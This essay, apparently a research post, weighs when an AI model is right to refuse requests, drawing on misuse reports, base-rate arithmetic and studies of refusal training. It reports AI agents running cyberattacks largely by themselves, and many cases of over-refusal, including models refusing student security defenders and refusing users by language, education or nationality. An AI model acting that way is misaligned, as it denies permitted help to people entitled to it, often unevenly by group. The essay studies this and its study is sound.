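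The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic thinks users were applying AI to more dangerous work, and the changes in technique are consistent with that. For example, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the higher scores. Most of the increase seems to have been in medium-risk accounts. Verizon reported that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version were rated high or critical risk.

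### From assistance to orchestration

The highest-risk user that Anthropic had observed was a state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign the company disrupted in November 2025. The group scored the full 100 points with only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out for how it combined them. It connected Claude Code to existing hacking tools and let the agent explore networks, exploit weaknesses and steal passwords largely by itself, while people directed the strategy and the final removal of data. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration.

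Anthropic (2025) described a criminal using a coding agent to carry out operations on victims' networks. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still described the benefits to attackers mainly as productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By September, Anthropic had reported that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in its latest set of cases. In one case, people linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

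Anthropic hand-picked these cases and they don't represent typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how many hackers work this way. The report cautions against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

Google's evidence suggests a similar direction but a somewhat slower pace. Its September findings, as reported in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), include a credential-theft campaign that an attacker planned, built and ran with AI in under six hours. Google also found a Chinese-linked espionage group asking models to write phishing lures and debug errors, much as hackers did in 2024. Google said at the time that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against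 real targets, but two months later it had. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server running a system that turned newly released software patches into attacks and launched them without a human involved. The system was connected to several companies' models and to others running locally, so a refusal by one model might not have stopped it.

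It isn't obvious whether this shift makes malicious requests easier to recognise. An agent running an attack may have plenty of evidence available. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers described in Anthropic's September report saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, and a model that reads those files has much more evidence than one that sees a single bug.

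But the same group had a lead agent divide the work among many others, and each may have received only a narrow, unremarkable task. It also ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect material from the web, including public US military contract postings. Downloading and summarising public documents is ordinary work whether a person or an agent asks for it.

### What a better count would record

To settle the question, a count would have to record what share of each banned account's requests were openly harmful, what share revealed a harmful purpose through their content, and what share were entirely ordinary. For example, one user might make 200 requests, asking for malware in 2, uploading material that reveals a harmful purpose in 18, and seeking routine help in the rest. Another might ask for malware in 180 of 200 requests. Anthropic's table would list both as malware developers, although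 90% of the first user's requests were ordinary, compared with at most 10% of the second's.

Anthropic could produce such a count from a random sample of requests in each account. Reviewers would judge each conversation without knowing the verdict on the user, and note whether the model answered. An average for each account would be more informative than a pooled total, because a few automated accounts sending thousands of requests could dominate the total. The sample would have to include scammers, propagandists, and the accounts with little documentation that this study dropped, since those users are the most likely to have made only ordinary requests.

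## The arithmetic of refusing requests that most people make innocently

Even a perfect count of what banned users asked for would leave out everyone else who asked for the same things. A developer has to weigh the harm that refusals would prevent against the number of innocent users who would be refused and how much each refusal would hurt them.

### Weighing a refusal

Take a single request. Let p be the probability that the sender is malicious, given everything the model can see. Let h be the harm that a refusal averts if the sender is malicious, and c the cost of a refusal to an innocent sender. On average, refusing does more good than harm only if

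p · h > (1 − p) · c

Dividing both sides by p · c gives h/c > (1 − p)/p, and the right-hand side is the number of innocent senders for each malicious one. So if 99 innocent people send a request for every malicious user who does, refusing the malicious user has to prevent more than 99 times as much harm as refusing one innocent person causes.

Because refused users can often get the same help elsewhere, h can be much smaller than the harm they go on to do. It is zero if a scammer would have stolen just as much with another translation service.

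To use made-up numbers, suppose a service receives 10 million translation requests a day, 1,000 of them from threat actors, and nothing in the texts distinguishes those 1,000 from the rest. Then p is 1 in 10,000, and h must exceed 9,999 times c. If a refusal takes 10 cents' worth of an innocent user's time, because they have to paste the text into another translator, refusing is worthwhile only if it averts more than about $1,000 of harm per malicious request.

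A scam that takes $5,000 from one victim might need 500 translated messages. If refusals would stop the scam, they would avert $10 of harm per message, a hundredth of what the rule requires. If they would make only one scammer in ten give up, they would avert an average of $1 per message.

Some malicious requests do look different from innocent ones. Suppose a developer finds a rule that refuses 90% of the malicious translation requests and only 5% of the innocent ones. Every day, it would refuse 900 malicious requests and 499,950 innocent ones, or about 555 innocent requests for each malicious one.

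Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The rule is 18 times as likely to flag a malicious request as an innocent one (90% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds of malice from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 555. A flagged request is therefore still very unlikely to be malicious. To refuse only one innocent request for each malicious one, while still catching 90% of the malicious ones, the developer would have to cut the error rate on innocent requests from 5% to about 0.009%.

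When malicious and innocent requests have indistinguishable text, any rule based on the text will refuse the same fraction of both. It will therefore refuse about 9,999 innocent requests for each malicious one, whether it refuses 1% of requests or all of them.

### How many people ask for the same things

Ten million translation requests a day is a low figure for ChatGPT. Its users were sending over 2.6 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 4.5% of its sampled messages as translation, which would be about 117 million a day at that volume. In the same sample, 10.6% of messages were requests to edit or critique text that the user supplied, and 4.2% were about computer programming.

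ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) gives the latest breakdown of messages from adults on individual plans. In September 2026, 28.1% sought practical guidance, 21.4% were writing tasks (which include translation and editing) and 20.2% sought information. The share for writing had fallen from 34.1% in July 2024, but total volume grew so fast that the number of writing requests still roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2025.

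These figures probably understate how many innocent people send the same kinds of requests as hackers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the source of the breakdown, leaves out business accounts and the company's coding tool Codex, and OpenAI says it therefore likely underrepresents business and technical use.

They also show that people at work would bear much of the cost, since about a third of the messages are work-related. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task, such as editing, coding or analysis, when they use it for work. A refusal probably costs someone with a deadline more than the estimated 10 cents.

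The number of malicious requests is much harder to find. The best clue is OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as to run them. OpenAI also says people use it to spot scams "millions of times a month". If that means three million, people use it to run scams at least a million times a month, or about 33,000 times a day. Even if all of these uses were translations, they would be only about 1 in 3,500 of the 117 million daily translation requests.

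This calculation is rough because OpenAI does not explain what it counts as a use and can only count the scams it recognises. "Up to" also means that scam use could be higher than a third of scam-spotting use. But suppose the true number of scam uses is ten times higher, and all of them are translations. Then about 1 in 350 translation requests is malicious, and refusing a malicious one would have to avert about $35 of harm, which is still more than the $10 in the example.

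For hacking, the available figures give only a lower bound on the share of malicious users. Mediasat reports that Anthropic disclosed having 40 million customers when it went public, and Anthropic's 832 banned accounts are about 1 in 48,000 of that number. The true share is higher, perhaps much higher, because the count covers only well-documented cases.

The scam-spotting estimate also shows that a high p doesn't always justify refusal. Suppose a model receives a message that is clearly part of a scam, and for every scammer working on such a message, three people are trying to check one. Then p is 1 in 4, and refusal is justified if h is more than three times c. But c is now more than 10 cents, because someone who gets no answer may go on to send the scammer their savings. The simple rule also leaves out a third option, which is to answer with a warning.

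### What training on the labels teaches

When a developer trains a model on investigators' labels, the model's estimate of how suspicious each kind of request is depends on the mixture of examples in the training set. That mixture can be very different from the mixture of requests in real use.

Suppose the training set contains 10,000 copies of the same polite translation request. The developer has marked 1,000 of them "refuse", because they came from banned accounts, and 9,000 "answer". Let q be the probability that the model gives to refusing. Developers commonly train models with log-loss, which penalises the model for each example by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct response. The total penalty is

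L(q) = −1,000 · log q − 9,000 · log(1 − q)

The penalty is smallest where its derivative is zero, which is where 1,000/q = 9,000/(1 − q), so q = 0.1. In general, a model trained this way on identical texts with mixed labels learns to refuse at the rate at which refusals appear in the training set. Real training doesn't reach the minimum exactly, and the model's earlier training also has some influence, but the examples push the model towards that rate.

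In the example service, only 0.01% of translation requests are malicious, but the model refuses 10% of all translation requests, which is a thousand times too often. Chatbots usually choose their responses partly at random, according to learned probabilities. This one would refuse a million translation requests a day, about 100 of them malicious. The other 900 malicious requests would go through, and the 100 refused users could try again with a 90% chance of success, so each refusal would prevent almost no harm.

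If the service always gave the most likely response instead, the model would answer everyone, unless the developer added enough banned accounts to the training set to make refusals more than half of the examples, in which case it would refuse everyone.

Scoring the model's own responses, as in reinforcement learning, leads to a similar problem. Suppose the developer rewards a correct refusal by h and penalises a wrongful one by c, and both values are accurate. The model learns to refuse whenever the average reward for refusing is positive. Because one training example in ten is malicious, that happens when h is more than 9 times c. But only one real request in ten thousand is malicious, so refusing is justified in actual use only when h is more than 9,999 times c. If the ratio falls between those two thresholds, the model learns to refuse requests it should answer, even though the developer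 chose accurate values.

Developers can correct for this by reweighting, which means making some examples count for more than others in the total penalty. To match the real base rate, each "refuse" example here should count about 1/1,111 as much as each "answer" example. The model then learns to refuse 0.01% of the time, or about 1,000 translation requests a day, and on average it refuses one malicious request every ten days. Reweighting fixes the over-refusal only by removing nearly all of the training's effect. It also requires knowing the real base rate, which companies can only estimate.

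In practice the two sets of texts won't be identical, and this can make things worse. A model will use any feature that helps it predict the labels, including features unrelated to harm. Suppose a training set has 1,000 "refuse" examples and 9,000 "answer" examples. 60% of the "refuse" examples come from investigations of a scam that worked in Urdu, while the "answer" examples are a sample of ordinary traffic in which 2% of requests involve Urdu. That makes 600 refusals and 180 answers for Urdu. If the model learns to go by language alone, it will refuse about 77% of Urdu requests and about 4% of the rest.

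Urdu is evidence of malice in this made-up service, because it is 30 times as common among malicious requests as among innocent ones. But only about 0.3% of the Urdu requests are malicious, so a model trained to refuse them would refuse about 154,000 innocent requests a day. Urdu would also stop being evidence of malice once the scammers moved to another language, but the model would keep refusing Urdu speakers until somebody retrained it.

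Language is a poor cue for identifying malicious users, even though many investigations involve foreign operators who need translation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million active users, Burmese is one of the three whose share of users has grown fastest since 2023. If a model learned from examples from a scam centre in Myanmar to treat Burmese as a sign of malicious use, all of those users would be affected. The same could happen with topics such as cryptocurrency or dating.

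A careful developer can prevent this by pairing each "refuse" example with "answer" examples in the same language, on the same topic and in the same tone. But thorough matching leads back to identical texts, some labeled "refuse" and others "answer". Finding out how far trained refusals spread in real models requires experiments.

### How much ordinary help is worth

The rule also needs a value for h, which depends on what the help does for a malicious user. Sometimes the help lets the user do something they could not have done otherwise, so a refusal they can't get around prevents all of the resulting harm. More often it saves them time or money, and a refusal prevents only the harm that they no longer consider worth the extra time or money.

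Researchers have rarely been able to measure this in a real operation, but Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (*Generative propaganda*, 2025) had an unusually good opportunity with DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet as part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from sites such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September they started using AI to rewrite other outlets' stories. The researchers could date the switch because one of the first articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

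The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. This comparison excludes a slack period of about two months just before the switch, and including it would have made the increase look larger. Wack and colleagues also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets persuaded readers, and the older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

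So AI seems to have made the operators more productive without making each article more effective. The study cannot rule out other changes at the site around the same time, such as new staff. The researchers also report that the site's articles became more varied, but their main measure is weak evidence of this because it averages how many topics each article mixes. A site could cover far more subjects, one per article, without raising its score.

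If OpenAI's model had refused to rewrite the articles, the operators could have gone back to copying them, and output might have fallen by more than half. It is less clear how much harm that would have prevented. Most of the articles were there to make the site look like a real news outlet, so that readers would believe the dozen or more invented stories it also carried. One of these accused Ukraine's president of buying luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated it. The site had been running since 2021, long before its operators used AI. Refusing to rewrite news stories would have left the site with fewer real ones, but the operators could still have written the yacht story themselves.

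More output also does little for an operation without an audience. One example is "Stop News", OpenAI's name for the Russian operation that split its scripts into two-sentence pieces for video prompts. The 56 videos on its TikTok channel averaged 105 likes, and its main X account for Africa had 172 followers. OpenAI saw no sign that the videos it examined on YouTube had spread any further.

The value of AI help with phishing depends on who gets it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, tested emails on 101 volunteers. Generic scam emails got 12% of recipients to click a link, while emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails both got 54%. AI therefore mainly saves labour for a group that already has an expert, but it more than quadruples the click rate for someone who could only have sent the generic email,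 which is close to giving them a new capability. The groups were small, though, and the AI tool also researched each target, so the increase can't all be due to better writing.

In the case reports, malicious users seem mostly to have saved time. The Chinese-speaking hackers who asked ChatGPT about automating their phishing with DeepSeek targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, among others. OpenAI thinks ChatGPT helped them make fewer language errors, write routine code faster and adjust more quickly when something failed. That could still help them get into a network they couldn't otherwise enter, and one break-in could do far more damage than a scam message. But thousands of other programmers want the same routine code. The hackers were also skilled enough to write it themselves, so a refusal would probably have delayed them by hours rather than stopped the operation.

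### Whether a model can judge misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers can't solve this problem by building better models. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on how somebody uses it. An attacker can leave out the details that would reveal the purpose of a request, and then the model lacks the information it needs, however intelligent it is.

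Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. They conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. Their argument fits the hackers who targeted Taiwan. Those hackers typically asked for short, formally polite emails from an academic or a conference organiser.

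Propagandists can do much the same with true information. A model that refused to write anything false would still summarise real news stories accurately, and the propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

The argument about emails is overstated. Plenty of malicious users reveal what they are doing, and a model can refuse them without refusing innocent requests for marketing emails. The argument is much stronger for attackers who are careful, or who become careful after a refusal. It also depends on the model seeing very little of the user's work. An AI agent that works in someone's files for hours may see the attachment as well as the email.

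In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting in which people use it. Cullen accepts a number of their points but objects to blanket statements that rule out either approach. The disagreement is narrower than the two papers' titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless. They make an exception for content that is harmful regardless of how people use it, such as sexual images of children.

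Narayanan and Kapoor's essay originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and corrected the essay, but added that many developers reasonably accept this trade-off, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. In terms of the rule, the model is equally unable to identify the harmful requests in both cases, but c is much lower for intimate images than for emails, and h is probably higher. A model can therefore have a sensible policy on requests it can't judge individually.

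The alternative is to stop the harm after the model has responded. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts work on the model with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, with particular speed limits and weather. For phishing, the equivalent is the recipient's email system, which can scan the attachment and check the link against a list of malicious sites. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such defences, though they concede that defending against misuse of AI places a large burden on the rest of society. These defences also help less against a romance scam, where there may be no malicious link to find and the victim sends the money willingly.

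An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of these criticisms of model-level safeguards compelling. It distinguishes hazards, which could cause harm, from harm that actually happens, and warns that reducing a hazard in one component may not reduce the harm. Developers can make this mistake with refusal training. They can easily measure how often a model refuses requests from a set of banned accounts, but that rate may rise sharply while the scammers carry on with a different translator.

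### When a rare malicious user is enough

Even when most senders are innocent, a tiny chance of malice justifies a refusal if h is large enough. The table shows how much harm a refusal must avert to be worthwhile for two values of c. Ten cents might be the cost of using another translator, and $10 the cost to a biologist who loses part of an hour looking something up.

| Share of senders who are malicious | Harm to avert if c is 10 cents | Harm to avert if c is $10 |
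| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 4 | $0.30 | $30 |
| 1 in 100 | $9.90 | $990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about $1,000 | about $100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about $100,000 | about $10 million |

Suppose one in a million people asking for a particular laboratory method wants to make a biological weapon. Suppose also that refusing such a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. Then h is $100 million, ten times the threshold in the table, and the model should refuse even though nearly all the people it turns away are biologists. But if the chance is 1 in 10 million, h is only $100,000 and the model should answer. Nobody can measure such a small probability, so people who agree about the rule can still disagree strongly about a particular request.

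Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helps a bioterrorist, since most of what a bioterrorist needs to ask is about general biology. This is a good argument against seeking that guarantee, but a weaker one against refusing the few requests that would help an attacker most and other people least, because a developer can refuse those without having to prevent every attack.

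Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, uses similar reasoning. Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. The rule also gives this result, since even if nine senders in ten are malicious, answering is better as long as h is less than a ninth of c. The constitution also notes that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, which is a reason to use a lower value for h.

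OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on presuming good intent. In an example from the first version, published in 2024, a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could use the same answer, but OpenAI wanted the model to assume the best and answer, and held the user responsible for any misuse. The model would refuse a user who openly asked for help with shoplifting.

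The two approaches give the same answer for shoplifting, but they can give different answers when the stakes are higher. Blaming the thief does not require estimating how many of the people asking are thieves or how much they will steal. That makes the presumption easy to apply to ordinary requests, but applying it to a request that could help somebody kill thousands of people would be reckless. OpenAI does not extend the presumption that far, and its models are supposed to withhold detailed instructions for biological and chemical weapons whatever reason the user gives.

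## Experiments on refusal training and on who gets refused

The calculations so far have covered requests whose text matches the training examples. Models trained to refuse those requests also refuse others that only resemble the examples, and researchers have been measuring the extent of this for several years.

Developers learned early that it is easy to train models to refuse. In Safety-Tuned LLaMAs (2023), Bianchi and colleagues mixed a few refusals of harmful prompts into ordinary training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that making these refusals about 5% of the data was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. But the trained models also refused some harmless prompts.

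XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, measures this error with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, does the same with 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories and a smaller set of especially hard ones. It also includes some toxic prompts, so a model can't do well simply by answering everything.

Both benchmarks use harmless prompts that sound harmful. The polite email from the scam compound doesn't sound harmful, so a model could pass both tests and still refuse the exporter who sends the same email. A developer who trained a model to refuse banned users' ordinary requests would need a test made up of everyday translation, editing and debugging requests.

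### What a model learns from a refusal

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what else a model learns when it learns to refuse a harmful prompt. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to remove the harm from the training prompts and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They call what is left a "refusal trigger".

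The researchers then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 whose makers had removed its refusals. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the researchers added harmless examples and gave each one four times the weight of a refusal, it still refused 71%. It refused looser paraphrases somewhat less often, but still refused 45% of the vaguest, such as a question about how to safely obtain documents from an office.

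Developers usually try to prevent this by adding ordinary requests, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. Xue and colleagues added about 22,000 of these from Alpaca, a standard collection, and the Llama model went from refusing no grade-school maths problems before safety training to refusing 96% of them. When they replaced the 22,000 examples with 248 based on the cleaned-up prompts, each with a helpful answer, it refused only 1%. So how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones seems to matter much more than how many there are.

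No major chatbot refuses that much arithmetic, so this training was clearly cruder than what companies do. The maths refusals also depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning and the Alpaca examples, the model refused no maths problems but still refused 98% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. The finding that refusals spread to closely related requests is therefore more reliable than the finding that they spread to maths.

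Lu and colleagues offer an explanation. Training a model to refuse a prompt x also changes the probability that it will refuse another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the two are to the model:

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how much a parameter update that fits the model to x also changes its response to x′. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and that ordinary safety training barely changed it. Refusals of both kinds of prompt therefore rose together. After training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, their two larger models refused more than 90% of the harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of the harmless ones.

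The wording of refusals in training data also affects how often a model answers safe requests. A typical refusal begins with a stock apology and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts and trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on the apology and reason together, 71% when trained on the reason alone, and 80% when the reason also named what was wrong with the particular request.

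Strangely, Kim and Kim got nearly as bad a result when they replaced the apology with "Thank you for asking!", which brought the figure down to 44%. Any fixed opening seems to encourage the model to link it to superficial features of the prompt. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, also blame repetitive refusals, and report that false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety examples rose from zero to 40%. It is hard to see why a model trained without safety examples would refuse 63% of safe prompts, so the trend is probably more informative than the levels.

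Another of Kim and Kim's experiments comes closer to the problem with banned users' requests. They attached the stock apology only to training responses whose prompts contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model's rate of answering harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. For "kill", the rate fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of only three of the 50 test questions. The rate for harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the chosen word was one of the others. So a few dozen examples can make a model less likely to answer harmless questions involving a word, and the effect can extend to other words.

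### More refusals do not always mean more safety

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation while answering other questions about politics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 40,000 refusals. Its refusal rate for manipulation rose from 9% to 85%, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the trained model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, a change that tests of harmful requests alone would not have detected.

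Over-refusal on this scale is avoidable. An earlier project, ThinkSafe, started from the same model and reported 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest, although its trained model gave more unsafe answers.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 finished models with public parameters and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had lower rates of both (0.8% and 0.2%), while Airavata, an Indian model, had much higher rates of both (41% and 12%).

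Lu and colleagues followed single models through training and found that the two kinds of refusal rise together. Hasan and Biswas compared models from developers who had used different data and methods, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with that finding. It is likely that more of the same safety data increases both kinds of refusal, and that better data improves the balance between them.

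### Why banned users' ordinary requests should be worse training data

In all of these training experiments, the prompts marked for refusal contained something harmful. A model trained on the filing cabinet prompt could in principle learn to refuse theft and ignore the cabinet, and with the right harmless examples, models partly did. The polite email contains nothing harmful, so removing the harm from it, as Xue and colleagues did with their prompts, would leave the entire email as the "refusal trigger". Training a model to refuse it would directly teach the refusals of harmless requests that Xue and colleagues got as a side effect.

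So I would expect each of these labels to cause more over-refusal than an ordinary safety example, and to prevent less harm.

This is an inference, because none of the studies above trained a model on requests from banned accounts or on identical texts with conflicting labels. The calculation for mixed labels in the previous section supports it, and so does Lu and colleagues' formula, since an exact copy of a prompt is as similar to it as any text can be.

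The effect could be smaller in practice because a company might add only a few thousand of these labels to a training set with millions of other examples, including many translation requests that were answered helpfully. Some banned users' requests also contain weak but real evidence of malicious intent, such as a demand for twenty short political comments in different voices, and a model might learn from that evidence instead.

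An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could train a small public model on identical translation requests, vary the share marked "refuse", and measure how often the model refuses to translate new emails in the same language and in others. A small dataset may be enough, since Kim and Kim found large effects with only 256 safety examples per model.

### Refusing the defenders

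In computer security, innocent and malicious users can need the same words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work.

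The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis.

Besides flat refusals, these figures include vague answers and advice to consult a professional, which Campbell and colleagues detected by searching for typical phrases. All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

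Students who said they had permission were refused more often. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the explanations and kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the explanations themselves seem to have made refusals more likely. Some of the gap could also come from the requests, because students may have been more likely to explain themselves when a request was sensitive.

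The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both an attack-related word and a claim of permission. Based on the published percentages, there were only about ten such requests, so the figure is weak evidence on its own.

A model has some reason to distrust such claims, because attackers can make them as easily as students can. But a claim is evidence of malice only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. If both make it equally often, the model should ignore it.

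Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only attack-related words and claims of permission did so 57% of the time, barely better than chance. The models were apparently reacting to the overall resemblance between the students' requests and harmful ones, so deleting a few words from a blocklist wouldn't solve the problem.

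The model refused no requests for help with log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacks. Training it to refuse banned hackers' questions about running servers could make it start refusing defenders who ask for help with such tasks.

### Language, nationality and education

Even without training on banned users' requests, models refuse at different rates in different languages, and they sometimes refuse less often in less common ones. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four small models 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the English prompts and 5% to 60% of the Somali ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused every English prompt but only 7% of the Somali ones.

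*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to innocent users. It tested four models in English and five Indian languages. Telling the models that the conversation was a safety test made them more cautious, and their refusals of benign requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages. That rise of about 4.5 points was about four times the 1.1-point rise in English. The study counted any answer without substantive help as a refusal, so some of these refusals may have been failures to understand a machine-translated prompt.

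Some newer models hardly refuse in any language. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest, refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. Medical questions are a fairly easy test, though, because few of them resemble requests for help with a crime.

Refusal rates also vary with the group a prompt mentions. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found some of the lowest refusal rates for prompts about Americans, Canadians and French people, and some of the highest for prompts about Mexicans. Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of benign prompts that referred to Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. These tests varied the subject of the prompt, not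 the sender, but people often write about their own communities.

A few studies have varied what the model is told about the user. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's refusals changed with a user's stated age, gender, ethnicity and even favourite American football team. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

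The same model answered these questions for other users, so it was refusing ones it could answer. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused questions on topics including nuclear power, weapons and drugs, but also anatomy and women's health. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase in refusals, although both gave less accurate answers to some of these users. The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way.

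Later work suggests that identity has less effect on refusals in newer models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time, while the much newer Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Google's second-generation Gemma models, however, refused more often than the first generation. The choice of model and task mattered so much that the researchers think earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. Their prompts assigned the persona to the model, not the user, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models treat different people.

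*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) also studied users who write imperfect English, using about 191,000 versions of real writing requests and 34 models. The least fluent prompts got noticeably worse answers than the most fluent ones. The study measured answer quality, not refusals, so it doesn't show whether the refusal gap that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in Claude 3 Opus still exists in current models.

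A model can tell that someone is writing in a second language without being given their biography. Imperfect English could therefore mislead a model trained on scam compounds' requests, as Urdu did in the earlier example.

### What better training can fix

Researchers have found several ways to reduce over-refusal while keeping most of the safety gains. The table shows results from three of the studies. Each used its own tests, so the rows are not comparable.

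| Change to the training data | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaned-up harmful prompts with helpful answers, in place of general examples (Xue and colleagues) | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Reasons without a stock apology (Kim and Kim) | 61% → 29%, including partial refusals | 2% → 6% |
| Benign counterparts of harmful prompts added (López-Ávila and colleagues) | 32.9% → 4.2% | 8.1% → 12.3% |

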